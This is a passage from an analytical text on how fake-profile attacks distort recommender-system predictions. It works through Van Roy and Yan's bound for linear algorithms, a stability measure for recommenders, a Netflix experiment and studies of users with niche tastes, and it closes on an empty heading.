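The exact calculation still takes too much computation when the algorithm's own predictions are used to simulate the user. The expected distortion for the fortieth product depends on every possible history of 39 ratings, and with five possible ratings there are about 2 × 10²⁷ histories. Van Roy and Yan gave this as their reason for replacing the imaginary user in their experiments with 1,000 real Netflix users who were not in the training data. They used each person's recorded ratings as the history and measured the difference between the clean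 and attacked scores along it. They called the result empirical RMS distortion and argued that it would be close to the theoretical quantity if the clean algorithm's probabilities were nearly correct.

The amount of computation is a weaker reason than it appears, because a few thousand simulated users would have given a good estimate without listing every history. A more serious obstacle was that one of the algorithms Van Roy and Yan tested, a nearest-neighbour method, produced only a single score for each film, so a simulation would have had no probabilities to draw from. They point out that one could construct probabilities with the right average, but many different sets have the same average, and each would create a different honest user.

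### Why they average over products

Van Roy and Yan considered using the largest distortion of any product instead of an average, but doubted that any algorithm could keep it small against every attack. They also argued that a large worst case does not make an algorithm useless, because a system may be reasonably robust if many manipulators target many products and only one succeeds.

Averaging can hide an attack that succeeds on only one film. Suppose an attack raises the score of one film by 0.4, or 1.6 stars on a five-star scale, and leaves the other 39 films in a user's history unchanged. The RMS distortion over the 40 films is 0.063, or about a quarter of a star. This is higher than the plain average of 0.01 because squaring gives the large change more influence, but it still looks harmless, even though the change would probably matter to the maker of a competing film.

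Van Roy and Yan also considered measuring the loss of quality in the list of products with the highest predictions. They rejected this measure mainly because it is not convex, and so is difficult to analyse. With a convex measure, the distortion of an equal blend of two predictions is never more than the average of their separate distortions. This property is useful for studying algorithms that blend predictions from clean and fake data.

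A list behaves differently because a film is either on it or not. Suppose a film needs a score of 0.70 to get onto the list, and damage is counted only if it appears there. The clean data give it 0.60, which causes no damage, and the fake data give it 0.90, which causes full damage. The average damage is therefore half. But an equal blend of the two scores is 0.75, which puts the film on the list and causes full damage.

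They also argue that Netflix judged entries in its prize competition by RMS error, which suggests that commercial systems aim to minimise convex measures. However, Netflix was comparing predictions with people's actual ratings, so its choice is weak evidence of which changes in prediction matter to users.

### When new ratings confirm the predictions

Researchers can also use an algorithm's own predictions to test it when there are no manipulators. Adomavicius and Zhang (2012), in *Stability of Recommendation Algorithms*, call an algorithm stable if adding some of its predictions to its training data would leave its other predictions unchanged. Suppose a system predicts that Ana will give Film 5 a 4 and Film 6 a 3. If she then gives Film 5 a 4, a stable system would still predict a 3 for Film 6.

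O'Mahony's group used "stability" to mean consistency under attack. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, instead use it for how well a recommender retains past patterns when its operator retrains it, and contrast it with plasticity, the ability to adapt to change.

Adomavicius and Zhang, in *Iterative Smoothing Technique for Improving Stability of Recommender Systems*, describe a test of their version in two phases. They train an algorithm on known ratings and predict all the missing ones. They then add a random selection of those predictions to the data as if users had submitted them, retrain the algorithm and predict the remaining ratings again. The result is the root mean squared shift:

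RMSS = √{Σ [P₁(u, i) − P₂(u, i)]² / m}

Here P₁ and P₂ are the first and second predictions of user u's rating of item i, and m is the number of ratings that the algorithm predicted both times. A perfectly stable algorithm has an RMSS of zero. In the researchers' earlier tests on Netflix data, user-based collaborative filtering had reached 0.47, almost half a star on a five-star scale. The table gives the results for a new sample of 105,256 Netflix ratings, along with each algorithm's error in predicting held-out ratings.

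| Algorithm | Prediction error (stars) | RMSS (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| User-based | 0.961 | 0.461 |
| Item-based | 0.958 | 0.439 |
| User and item averages | 0.962 | 0.147 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.937 | 0.121 |

The user-based method and the simple averaging method were almost equally accurate, but the user-based method's predictions shifted three times as far. One likely reason is that user-based filtering compares two users by the films both have rated. Users in this sample had rated about 35 of the 3,000 films on average, so many pairs had few films in common. Adding a rating, even one that only confirms a prediction, can therefore change which users the algorithm treats as similar.

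Adomavicius and Zhang also tried to make algorithms more stable by repeatedly retraining them on the real ratings and their own predictions. This reduced the RMSS of the user-based method from 0.461 to 0.246 and its prediction error from 0.961 to 0.941. They did not test this on data with fake profiles. If the data contained fake profiles, each round would also train the algorithm on predictions that those profiles had influenced.

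Adomavicius and Zhang's test and Van Roy and Yan's thought experiment both simulate honest behaviour from an algorithm's predictions, then measure how far other predictions move. Adomavicius and Zhang add the simulated ratings to the training data and count any shift this causes as instability. Van Roy and Yan add theirs only to the active user's history, which is the same for the clean and attacked systems, so the differences they measure come from the fake data.

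Adomavicius and Zhang's simulated users also always give the predicted rating, while Van Roy and Yan's sometimes give a rating the algorithm did not predict. In the worked example, a user who always gave the most probable rating would like every product, and the divergence would fall from 0.025 for the first product to 0.0005 for the second. The simulation would leave out users who dislike the first product, who account for almost all of the distortion in the second prediction.

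An algorithm can also be perfectly stable and still be permanently vulnerable to fake accounts. An algorithm that predicts each product's average rating for every user has an RMSS of zero, because adding a rating equal to the average does not change the average. But in the worked example, the fake profiles lower its prediction for every product from 0.90 to 0.82. Because the algorithm ignores the active user's history, its RMS distortion is still 0.08 after a hundred ratings.

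## How far fake ratings can shift predictions under this baseline

Van Roy and Yan proved that for some algorithms, which they call linear, the average distortion from an attack shrinks towards zero as the active user rates more products, whatever ratings the fake accounts contain. The algorithm that predicts each product's average rating does not recover in this way.

### Linear algorithms

Let x be a complete set of ratings, with one for each product, and let P(x | W) be the probability that a probabilistic algorithm gives it after training on the data W. The algorithm is linear if, for any data sets W₁ and W₂ with M₁ and M₂ profiles,

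P(x | W₁, W₂) = [M₁/(M₁ + M₂)] × P(x | W₁) + [M₂/(M₁ + M₂)] × P(x | W₂)

Training on the pooled data gives the same distribution as training on each data set separately and averaging the results, weighted by the number of profiles in each set.

It matters that x is a complete set of ratings, because blending the data separately for each product gives different probabilities. In the earlier example, users like each product with probability 0.9 according to the clean data and 0.1 according to the fake data. The probability of liking both of the first two products is therefore 0.81 under the clean data and 0.01 under the fake data. With 10% fake profiles, a linear algorithm gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.73, that a user likes both. The averaging algorithm blends the data for each product separately, which gives 0.82 for each product and 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67, for both.

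The linear algorithm keeps the two populations separate, so a like for the first product can raise its prediction for the second product to 0.89. The averaging algorithm's prediction stays at 0.82.

Van Roy and Yan show that the linear algorithms are exactly the kernel density estimators, an existing family of statistical methods. Applying the rule repeatedly splits the data into single profiles, so the algorithm's distribution is the unweighted average of the distributions it would learn from each profile alone. Every account starts with the same weight, however many products it rates and however extreme its ratings are. The fake share r in the bound is therefore a share of accounts, although Van Roy and Yan sometimes describe it as a share of ratings.

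### The bound and its proof

For any linear algorithm, the KL distortion over the first n products satisfies

KL distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln[1/(1 − r)]

The proof has four steps.

1. The algorithm's successive predictions multiply to give the probability of the complete set of ratings. The logarithms of the ratios between clean and attacked predictions therefore add up. This is the chain rule of information theory, and it means that the expected divergences for all the products sum to a single divergence between P(x | Y) and P(x | Y, Z).
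2. None of these divergences is negative, so the first n products contribute no more than that total.
3. By linearity, P(x | Y, Z) = (1 − r) × P(x | Y) + r × P(x | Z). The last term can't be negative, so the blended probability of any set of ratings is at least 1 − r times the clean probability.
4. The ratio P(x | Y)/P(x | Y, Z) is therefore never more than 1/(1 − r). The total divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most ln[1/(1 − r)]. Dividing by n gives the bound.

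The third step is the reason an attack can't keep working. With 10% fake accounts, linearity means that the attacked algorithm must give any set of ratings at least 90% of the probability that the clean algorithm gives it. Suppose a user likes ten films in a row, and the clean algorithm gave each like a probability of 0.9 while the attacked one gave it 0.5. The attacked algorithm would then have given the ten likes together only 0.3% of the probability that the clean one did, far below the 90% minimum. Its predictions therefore have to move back towards the clean ones before the errors accumulate that far.

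Van Roy and Yan define total distortion as n times the KL distortion. Its upper bound is close to r when r is small. With 10% fake accounts, the bound is 0.105. In the earlier example, total distortion is 0.091 after four products and within 1% of the bound after ten, so the bound can't be lowered without further assumptions about the data or the algorithm.

The bound holds for any number of products and any honest data, even if the manipulators coordinate and know the algorithm, every honest rating and the order in which the active user will inspect products. The theorem assumes this order is fixed in advance, but the proof also works if each rating determines which product comes next, because the probabilities along any path multiply in the same way. The bound therefore covers a system that always shows the product with the highest prediction, provided the clean and attacked predictions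 are compared for the same product. Van Roy and Yan note that Gossner and Tomala had used similar ideas to study how much a decision-maker loses by starting from mistaken beliefs. Here the mistaken beliefs come from the fake data, and the active user's ratings gradually correct them.

### The bound in units of ratings

RMS distortion is at most the square root of half the KL distortion, so for a linear algorithm

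RMS distortion ≤ √{[1/(2n)] × ln[1/(1 − r)]}

The table shows how many ratings it takes for this formula to guarantee an RMS distortion below 0.05, or a fifth of a star.

| Fake share of accounts | Limit on total KL distortion | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 139 |

Van Roy and Yan write that even if manipulators supply half of all ratings, predictions for users with long histories will barely change on average. The guarantee is this strong only for users with well over a hundred ratings. Users in their Netflix sample had rated about 40 of its films on average. With 40 ratings and half the accounts fake, the formula allows an RMS distortion of up to 0.093, or more than a third of a star. The real distortion may be much smaller, because converting from KL to RMS distortion loosens the bound considerably.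 In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, the RMS distortion after one rating is 0.080, while the formula allows up to 0.23.

The operator also has to supply r. In practice, r would be a guess at the largest plausible share of fake accounts, because an operator who could count them exactly could usually delete them.

### What the average leaves open

Van Roy and Yan use the bound to advise operators. Suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without an attack. If 10% of the data are fake, they say, the system can still predict correctly 75% of the time by requiring each new user to rate at least 21 products before it recommends anything.

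The formula gives a distortion of 0.0501 for 21 ratings and 0.0489 for 22, and elsewhere the paper uses 22 as the number that brings the distortion below 0.05. It may use 21 here because the first recommendation would then be the 22nd prediction.

The paper's inequality relating distortion to accuracy for binary predictions is missing a factor of two. With the correction, an RMS distortion of 0.05 can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 70%. Guaranteeing 75% requires 85 ratings.

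Even the corrected figure is an average over the first 22 predictions, and the user in this example never sees the first 21 as recommendations. The operator needs to know about the 22nd, which the bound doesn't directly cover.

An attack can have most of its effect on the last prediction. Suppose a site has 1,010 accounts, of which 101 are fake, and every account has rated the same 22 films. Exactly 100 of the 909 honest users share one set of ratings for the first 21 films, and all 100 liked the 22nd. The fake accounts copy those 21 ratings but give the 22nd film a dislike. The algorithm predicts from the accounts that exactly match the active user's history, which makes it linear.

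An active user who gave the same 21 ratings now matches 100 honest accounts and 101 fake ones. The predicted chance that this user will like the 22nd film falls from 100% to just under 50%, so the system wrongly predicts a dislike. Everyone else gave at least one rating that the fakes didn't copy, so their predictions for the 22nd film don't change. Accuracy on that film falls by 11 percentage points, and the RMS shift in its predictions is 0.167. The average RMS distortion over all 22 films is still below 0.049, as the theorem requires.

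The bound alone would allow an even larger shift. Multiplying the squared RMS distortion by n gives the total squared shift, which can't exceed 0.5 × ln[1/(1 − r)], or 0.053 when r is 0.1. If all of it fell on one product, that product's RMS shift would be √0.053, or 0.23, which is nearly one star out of five.

Linear algorithms can't actually reach 0.23 with 10% fake accounts. Let w be the weight on the fake data after the user has built up some history. The attacked prediction is then

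(1 − w) × clean prediction + w × fake prediction

On a scale from 0 to 1, fake ratings can shift a prediction by at most w, the weight on the fake data. The odds on the fake data, w/(1 − w), start at r/(1 − r). Observing a user's history multiplies these odds by the history's probability under the fake data divided by its probability under the clean data. The simulated users produce histories with the clean probabilities, so this ratio averages at most 1, and the average odds never exceed r/(1 − r), which is 1/9 here.

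Because w × (1 − w) is at most 1/4, w² is at most a quarter of the odds. The average squared shift for any one product is therefore at most 1/36, so the RMS shift is at most 1/6, or about 0.167. The attack on the 22nd film comes very close to this limit.

The loss of accuracy has a similar limit. If the clean system's prediction is right with probability p, the attack can overturn it only when (1 − w) × p is at most one half. The loss is then 2p − 1, which is at most w/(1 − w). On average, the loss is at most 1/9. A system that would have been right about the next product 80% of the time is still right at least 69% of the time, however many ratings the user has given.

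Neither limit shrinks as the history grows. A long history makes the fakes irrelevant to most users, but predictions for the few who still resemble them can shift a lot. Longer histories also reduce the proportion of products that an attack can seriously affect, but any one product an attacker chooses remains as exposed as before.

### Algorithms that become linear with more data

An exactly linear algorithm must learn from each profile separately, and algorithms that look for patterns across many profiles may predict better. Van Roy and Yan therefore define a broader class, the asymptotically linear algorithms. Suppose an algorithm trains on honest profiles from one population and fake profiles from another, in fixed proportions. It is asymptotically linear if, as the number of profiles grows, the distribution it learns from the pooled data converges to the weighted average of the distributions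 it would learn from the honest and fake profiles separately.

For these algorithms, the probability that the distortion exceeds the linear bound by more than any chosen margin falls to zero as the data grow. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem for linear algorithms, partly because it doesn't specify how many profiles are enough. The linear theorem also covers a manipulator who studies the honest accounts and designs each fake profile in response to them, while this guarantee assumes that the fake profiles are independent draws from a fixed population.

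Many algorithms satisfy linearity because they are consistent, meaning that with enough data they learn the true distribution of users' opinions. A consistent algorithm learns the distribution of whichever population, honest or fake, supplies its profiles. Pooled profiles come from a mixture of the two populations, so the algorithm learns a weighted average of the two distributions, as linearity requires.

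Van Roy and Yan prove this under two conditions on the set of populations for which the algorithm is consistent. The set must contain every mixture of any two of its populations. Different populations in the set must produce different patterns of observed ratings, because otherwise it would be impossible to tell them apart with any amount of data.

The second condition is hard to guarantee when people choose what to rate. If only people who expect to enjoy horror films watch them, the observed ratings may look the same whether everyone else would hate those films or find them dull. Van Roy and Yan's example algorithm, naive Bayes, avoids the problem by assuming that every rating is equally likely to be missing, whatever the film and the user's opinion of it. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in their data.

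Van Roy and Yan also use the theorem to explain why other researchers had found probabilistic latent semantic analysis and principal component analysis relatively robust to fake profiles. They say both methods are asymptotically linear under certain assumptions about the data.

### A nearest-neighbour method that doesn't recover

Nearest-neighbour algorithms predict from the accounts most similar to the active user's. O'Mahony and colleagues earlier proved a limit on the error that fake accounts can cause in one such algorithm. They assumed that every user rates every product and that fake accounts rate like honest users except on one target product. Van Roy and Yan constructed a case in which users skip some products and longer rating histories don't reduce the error caused by fake accounts.

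In the example, all honest users like the odd-numbered films and dislike the even-numbered ones. Each honest account rates both films in a pair or neither, and every possible combination of rated and skipped pairs appears once. For each honest account, the manipulators create a fake one that copies all its ratings and fills the skipped pairs with the opposite opinions. With four films, the accounts are as follows.

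| Account | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | Like | Dislike | Like | Dislike |
| Honest B | Like | Dislike | – | – |
| Honest C | – | – | Like | Dislike |
| Honest D | – | – | – | – |
| Fake A | Like | Dislike | Like | Dislike |
| Fake B | Like | Dislike | Dislike | Like |
| Fake C | Dislike | Like | Like | Dislike |
| Fake D | Dislike | Like | Dislike | Like |

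The algorithm adds a point to an account's similarity score for each rating that agrees with the active user's and subtracts one for each that disagrees. To predict the active user's rating of a film, it finds the most similar accounts among those that have rated the film, including all ties, and averages their ratings.

The active user starts with no history, so the six accounts that have rated Film 1 are equally similar to the user. Four like it and two don't, so the prediction is 2/3 instead of 1. After the user likes the film, the most similar accounts are the four that also liked it, and their ratings all correctly predict that the user will dislike Film 2.

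For Film 3, the most similar accounts with a rating are Honest A, Fake A and Fake B, and their ratings again average 2/3. Honest B is just as similar to the user but has not rated Film 3, so it is left out of the average, while its fake copy is included and gives the wrong rating. Once the user has liked Film 3, Fake B is no longer among the most similar accounts, and the prediction for Film 4 is correct.

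On a longer list, the same thing happens with every pair. The user's ratings eliminate the fakes that were wrong about the last pair. They also eliminate the honest accounts that skipped it, because those accounts now have fewer agreements. Other fakes, which have matched the user so far, are ready to be wrong about the next pair. Half of the predictions are off by 1/3, so after any even number of films the RMS distortion is

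√[(1/2) × (1/9)] = 1/(3√2) ≈ 0.24

From the seventh film onwards, the bound for a linear algorithm with half of its accounts fake is lower than this nearest-neighbour algorithm's distortion. After 40 films, the bound is 0.093.

The example proves that the bound doesn't hold for nearest-neighbour algorithms in general, but it requires very unusual data. With 40 films, it needs more than a million honest accounts and as many fake ones, each copied in part from a particular honest account. The system's like-or-dislike predictions also remain correct, because a prediction of 2/3 still counts as a like, so the binary prediction distortion is zero throughout. Van Roy and Yan accept that a nearest-neighbour algorithm could be designed to handle this case, but say it is difficult to know whether a given variation would behave well in every relevant situation.

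### The Netflix experiment

To see how much the difference matters with real ratings, Van Roy and Yan took a random sample of 5,000 users and 500 films from Netflix's public data. The sample contained about 200,000 ratings, roughly 8% of those possible. They treated 4,000 of the users as honest and trained the algorithms on their ratings. They used the other 1,000 in place of simulated users to save computation.

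Van Roy and Yan then added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the accounts. To promote the same 250 films, half of the total, each fake profile gave them the top rating. For each of the other films, Van Roy and Yan drew the fake ratings at random from those honest users had given that film. They then deleted fake ratings at random until the fake profiles were as sparse as the honest ones.

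This design spreads the fake ratings evenly over the films. Each film received about 36 fake ratings in the smallest attack (the 10% condition) and about 320 in the largest. Honest ratings are usually much less even, since some films have far larger audiences than others. If an obscure film had only 36 honest ratings, about half of its ratings in the 10% condition would therefore have been fake.

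Van Roy and Yan compared three algorithms:

- Kernel density estimation is linear. It weights each account by how closely its ratings match the active user's history. It then treats the account's rating of the next film as the most likely one, with nearby ratings less likely. An account that hasn't rated the film counts as giving each of the five ratings an equal chance.
- Naive Bayes is asymptotically linear if its assumptions hold. It sorts users into groups, estimates how each group rates each film and uses the active user's history to judge which groups that user probably belongs to.
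- The k-nearest-neighbour algorithm, or kNN, averages the ratings of the ten most similar accounts, adjusted for how generously each account rates. It uses a film's average rating until the active user has rated two films.

They measured the distortion for histories of up to 40 ratings and published the results as curves. The table summarises them.

| Algorithm | Distortion, short histories | Distortion, long histories | Compared with the linear bound | Error without an attack, long histories |
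|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Lowest | Much lower than kNN | Always below it | Between the other two |
| Naive Bayes | Higher than kernel density estimation | Much lower than kNN | Always below it | Lowest |
| kNN | Higher than kernel density estimation | Highest | Exceeds it by far | Highest |

At 40 ratings, the bound is 0.036, 0.067 and 0.093 for the three attack sizes, or about a seventh to just over a third of a star. Both robust algorithms stayed below these values, although the theorem did not guarantee this, because it covers simulated users and these were real. This is some evidence that the bound remains useful outside the thought experiment. The distortion of all three algorithms, including kNN, grew with the number of fakes and fell as users rated more films. kNN's failure in the constructed example is therefore more extreme than its behaviour on the Netflix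 data.

Manipulation shifts predictions from kernel density estimation less than those from a nearest-neighbour algorithm, partly because they are less informative even without manipulation. Van Roy and Yan give an example in which half of the honest accounts like every film and the other half have rated nothing. Manipulators then add the same number of accounts, half of which dislike every film and half of which are blank. The nearest-neighbour algorithm's first prediction falls from 1 to 1/2. With kernel density estimation, it falls from about 3/4 to 1/2, because the honest blank accounts had already pulled it towards the middle. This effect could have been strong for users with short histories in the Netflix sample, where 92% of the ratings were missing.

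Van Roy and Yan tested only one kind of attack, which earlier researchers had found effective mainly against nearest-neighbour algorithms and their variants. A different attack might have done more damage to naive Bayes in particular, because its guarantee depends on assumptions that the data may not meet.

The experiment also measured prediction error only for algorithms trained on the honest data, so it shows how far the fake ratings moved the predictions, but not whether the predictions became less accurate. The test users' actual ratings were available, so the same program could have calculated the error after each attack.

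Without an attack, the errors were between about 0.24 and 0.28, or roughly one star. Netflix's system had an error of 0.238 on a different and larger test set, and the company was offering a million dollars to anyone who could reduce it to 0.214. Van Roy and Yan describe the algorithms' accuracy as reasonable but not competitive, and don't recommend using them unchanged.

They suspected that such a small improvement was worth so much because many films have similar predicted ratings, and slightly better predictions could identify the best of them. If so, a small distortion could also change which films reach the top of a user's list, and RMS distortion doesn't measure changes in order.

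## When real users differ from the algorithm's predictions

The two robust algorithms passed their test on real Netflix users, but other data may include people whose tastes the algorithm predicts incorrectly. For these people, distortion can be large even though the attack does no harm, or small even though the recommendations are useless.

### The circularity objection

Van Roy and Yan test an algorithm against an honest user whom they define using that same algorithm. The objection to this has five steps.

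1. Distortion is the distance between the clean and attacked predictions.
2. Its average runs over users whose ratings follow the clean predictions.
3. The clean predictions are therefore right for these users, whatever the clean data contain, and every departure from them counts as an error.
4. Real people's ratings don't come from the algorithm, and its clean predictions may be wrong about them.
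5. A small distortion therefore shows that the attacked system still agrees with the clean one, but not that either system predicts real people well.

Steps 1 and 2 restate the definitions, and step 3 follows from them. Few people would deny step 4, so the dispute is about how often the clean predictions are wrong and by how much. The theorem still holds, but the objection limits what an operator can conclude from a low figure. The earlier algorithm that always makes the same prediction is an extreme example.

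### A user who dislikes nine products in ten

In the earlier example, the clean data gave every product a 0.9 chance of a like, the fake data gave it 0.1, and fake profiles were 10% of the total. Suppose a real person joins who dislikes nine products in ten. Each dislike multiplies the odds the algorithm gives to the fake data by nine, and each like divides them by nine, so the attacked prediction depends only on how many more dislikes than likes the person has given. The last two columns of the table differ only in assuming that 1% of the honest accounts share this person's taste.

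| Dislikes minus likes so far | Clean, nobody similar | Attacked, nobody similar | Clean, 1% similar | Attacked, 1% similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If nobody in the honest data has similar taste, the clean system's prediction stays at 0.90 no matter how many products the person dislikes, while the attacked system's prediction soon settles near 0.10. For people with this taste, the RMS distortion is 0.69 over the first ten products and approaches 0.80 as they rate more. Yet the attacked system ends up right nine times in ten, while the clean system is right one time in ten because it always predicts a like.

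The theorem's limit for ten products is 0.073. The example doesn't contradict this limit, because the theorem averages over simulated users, and only about one simulated user in 110 million would dislike at least nine of the first ten products. The person in the example therefore has almost no weight in the measure.

The result is different if even one honest account in a hundred has similar taste. The clean system can then identify the person's taste after a few dislikes. The attacked system does so sooner because the fake profiles happen to resemble this person, but the advantage is brief, and by the last row the two predictions are almost equal. The circularity is therefore most serious when the honest data contain nobody like the active user, or when the algorithm can't use the user's history to find similar people. The second problem affects every user if the algorithm predicts each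 product's average rating.

### A limit that holds for every user

Part of the guarantee holds without any model of the user. Van Roy and Yan don't state this result, but it follows from one step of their proof.

The logarithmic loss on a prediction is −ln of the probability that the system assigned to the rating the person chose. The loss is near zero when a confident prediction is right and large when it is wrong. The sum of the losses over a person's ratings is −ln of the probability that the system assigned to the whole sequence.

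As that proof showed, a linear algorithm under attack still gives every complete set of ratings at least 1 − r times its clean probability, where r is the fake share of accounts. The same is true of any person's first n ratings, because their probability is the sum over all the complete sets that begin with them. Taking logarithms gives

attacked cumulative loss ≤ clean cumulative loss + ln[1/(1 − r)]

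With 10% fake accounts, the attack can add at most 0.105 to any person's total loss. This bound holds for any sequence of ratings, even one to which the clean algorithm assigned a probability near zero, because it does not rely on averaging over users.

| Person's first ten ratings | Clean loss | Attacked loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nine likes, one dislike | 3.25 | 3.36 |
| One like, nine dislikes | 20.83 | 5.55 |

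The person with typical taste loses almost exactly the maximum. For the person with unusual taste, the attack reduces the loss by more than 15.

The inequality limits lost accuracy but not changed predictions, because it keeps the attacked loss from rising far above the clean loss but doesn't limit how far it can fall below. Predictions can therefore move by 0.8 on every product without violating the inequality, provided they don't become much worse overall. Distortion, by contrast, counts movement in either direction as damage.

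The limit also applies to a running total. Suppose someone dislikes the first ten products and then likes the eleventh. The attacked system assigned a probability of only about 0.1 to that like, so its loss on this product exceeds the clean system's by 2.2. The inequality allows this because the attacked system's total loss on the first ten products was much lower.

A limit on logarithmic loss also does not protect the share of correct like-or-dislike predictions. Suppose the clean data give the first product a 0.99 chance of a like and every later product 0.51, while the fake data give 0.01 and 0.49. Fakes are again 10% of accounts. A person dislikes the first product and likes the next 60. The first rating raises the weight on the fake data from 10% to 92%, which puts the attacked system's prediction for the second product just below 0.5. Each later like reduces that weight only slightly,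 so the attacked system predicts a dislike for all 60. The clean system is right about 60 of the 61 products and the attacked system is right about none, although the attacked system's total logarithmic loss is lower. The example is contrived, but many products on a real site may have predictions close to the threshold that changes the recommendation.

The inequality guarantees only that the attack won't make predictions much worse than the clean system's, which may already be bad for some users. The guarantee covers algorithms that are exactly linear, but not nearest-neighbour methods.

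### How nearly correct the clean predictions must be

Van Roy and Yan partly answer the objection. They argue that held-out users, like those in the Netflix test, give nearly the same distortion as simulated users if the clean predictions are nearly correct. This is true, since the two kinds of user would then behave in nearly the same way. But their experiment doesn't test this claim, because they calculated distortion only for the held-out users.

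With short histories, even a modest error in the clean predictions makes the simulated distortion too low. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, the RMS distortion over the first four products is 0.092 for simulated users. If real people like 85% of products instead of 90%, it is 0.117, more than a quarter higher. If they like 60%, it is 0.25.

Differences between real users and the algorithm's predictions matter less over long histories. A person who likes 60% of products still gives more likes than dislikes, so the weight on the fake data eventually disappears, and so does the distortion. In this example, that happens as long as the clean predictions fit the person better than the fake data do, even if they aren't nearly correct.

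The prediction errors that Van Roy and Yan published don't show whether their algorithms met the condition. The errors were about one star, but even perfect probabilities leave some error because people are partly unpredictable. If everyone had a 90% chance of liking each product, a system that knew this would still have an RMS error of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can check the condition for the nearest-neighbour method, because it doesn't predict probabilities.

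A calibration test would be more informative. It checks, for instance, whether people like about 70% of the films that the system gives them a 70% chance of liking. Passing this test isn't enough, however. If half of all users like 90% of films and the other half like 50%, a system that always predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated over the whole population, but its prediction is off by 20 percentage points for every user.

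### Newcomers and obscure films

Newcomers are exposed because they have given no ratings that could reduce the weight on the fake data, so that weight stays at its starting value. This has little to do with wrong predictions. When newcomers arrive, the algorithm can use only the population average to predict their ratings, and that average may be accurate for them as a group.

The Netflix test contained few real newcomers, if any. For each history length n, Van Roy and Yan picked n films at random from those a test user had rated and put them in random order. A "short history" was therefore a small sample from the record of someone who might have rated dozens of films. A real newcomer may start with the best-known titles, or with whatever the site displays first. A history of 40 ratings requires a user who has rated at least 40 films, which was about the average in the sample. Many test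 users must have rated fewer, and the paper doesn't explain how these users were counted in the averages for long histories. Those averages may mostly describe heavy users.

Obscure films are another problem, especially for the kernel density algorithm. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 honest accounts have rated a film. The 99% who haven't rated it pull the prediction towards an even split, and for a user with no history the algorithm gives each of the five ratings a probability between 19.8% and 20.8%. Its simulated users are therefore almost as likely to give the film one star as five, whereas real people who seek out an obscure film probably have a stronger opinion of it.

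This insensitivity also keeps the distortion low, as in the earlier example with blank accounts. If the 40 honest ratings average three stars and 36 fake accounts give the film five, the kernel density prediction for a new user rises by less than 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the nearest-neighbour prediction rises by 0.24, or almost a star.

### Minority tastes

People with minority tastes can have long histories. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) measures an item's popularity by the number of users who have interacted with it, then averages the popularity of everything each user has chosen. It labels users below the median "niche", a broad category that covers up to half the population. It found significantly many highly active niche users and significantly few highly active users with mainstream preferences. Highly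 active niche users may easily satisfy a rule that requires 22 ratings before the first recommendation, but the rule may still not help much if few honest accounts resemble theirs.

Whether a recommender serves minorities badly depends on the data. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) compared children with the adult or young-adult majority in three data sets, where children were between 4% and 8% of users. The table gives the results for a matrix-factorisation algorithm. Accuracy is NDCG over the first 50 recommendations (higher is better). Genre mismatch is the distance between the genres a person had chosen before and those the system recommended (lower is better).

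| Data | Accuracy, children | Accuracy, majority | Genre mismatch, children | Genre mismatch, majority | Accuracy for children, trained on children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.197 |
| Books | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.034 |
| Music | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.033 |

Although children were a minority of users, they received more accurate music recommendations than the majority. Ungruh and colleagues suggest this is because children preferred popular songs, which recommenders tend to favour. Children's film recommendations were less accurate than the majority's. The difference in accuracy for books was not statistically significant, but the recommended genres suited children less well.

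Results for niche users also depend on how researchers carry out the study. Liem, van Ossenbruggen and Hollink reproduced three studies, of films, music and books, that had reached different conclusions about these users. They identified four possible sources of the disagreement: the data, the algorithms, the way users were grouped and the evaluation method.

These studies involved no fake accounts. When an attack does use them, the people it affects most are not always those whom the system predicts badly. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) added fake users to Gowalla, a data set of visits to places, and counted a real user as affected if a promoted item appeared among that user's first 50 recommendations. Across ten checks during training, most users were never affected, and almost nobody was affected every time. Users whose data the system fitted most closely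 were affected more often than those whose data it fitted poorly.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the fake profiles create a false link between things people have chosen and the promoted item, and a system that has learned a person's pattern of choices in detail is more likely to pick up that link. However, a system that fits the training data closely may not predict new choices accurately, and the count includes users who would have seen the item anyway. Many users also moved in and out of the affected group during training, and some of that movement could have been ordinary variation in the lists. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an attack mainly harms people with unusual tastes.

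The choice of fake profiles may matter more than whether a taste is common. In a study of selective promotion, Yan and colleagues defined their target group as the users who had chosen every item in a certain set. They also tested older attacks that they class as aimed at everyone. On the Steam data, one of these older attacks put the promoted item in the top five recommendations of 27.87% of the target group but only 0.27% of other users. The percentages for the target group are consistent with a group of 61 users, 17 of whom would have seen the item. The system's overall hit rate was 7.967% with and without the attack, so the attack could not have been detected from site-wide accuracy.

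Differences in how honest users behave can also affect everyone's recommendations. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) examines rating systems that give popular items more exposure. It finds that a malicious reviewer does more harm by attacking a few items than by attacking many, and that users who react against popularity partly offset the damage. A simulation whose users are too similar could therefore misestimate the effect of manipulation on typical users too.

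### Three possible repairs

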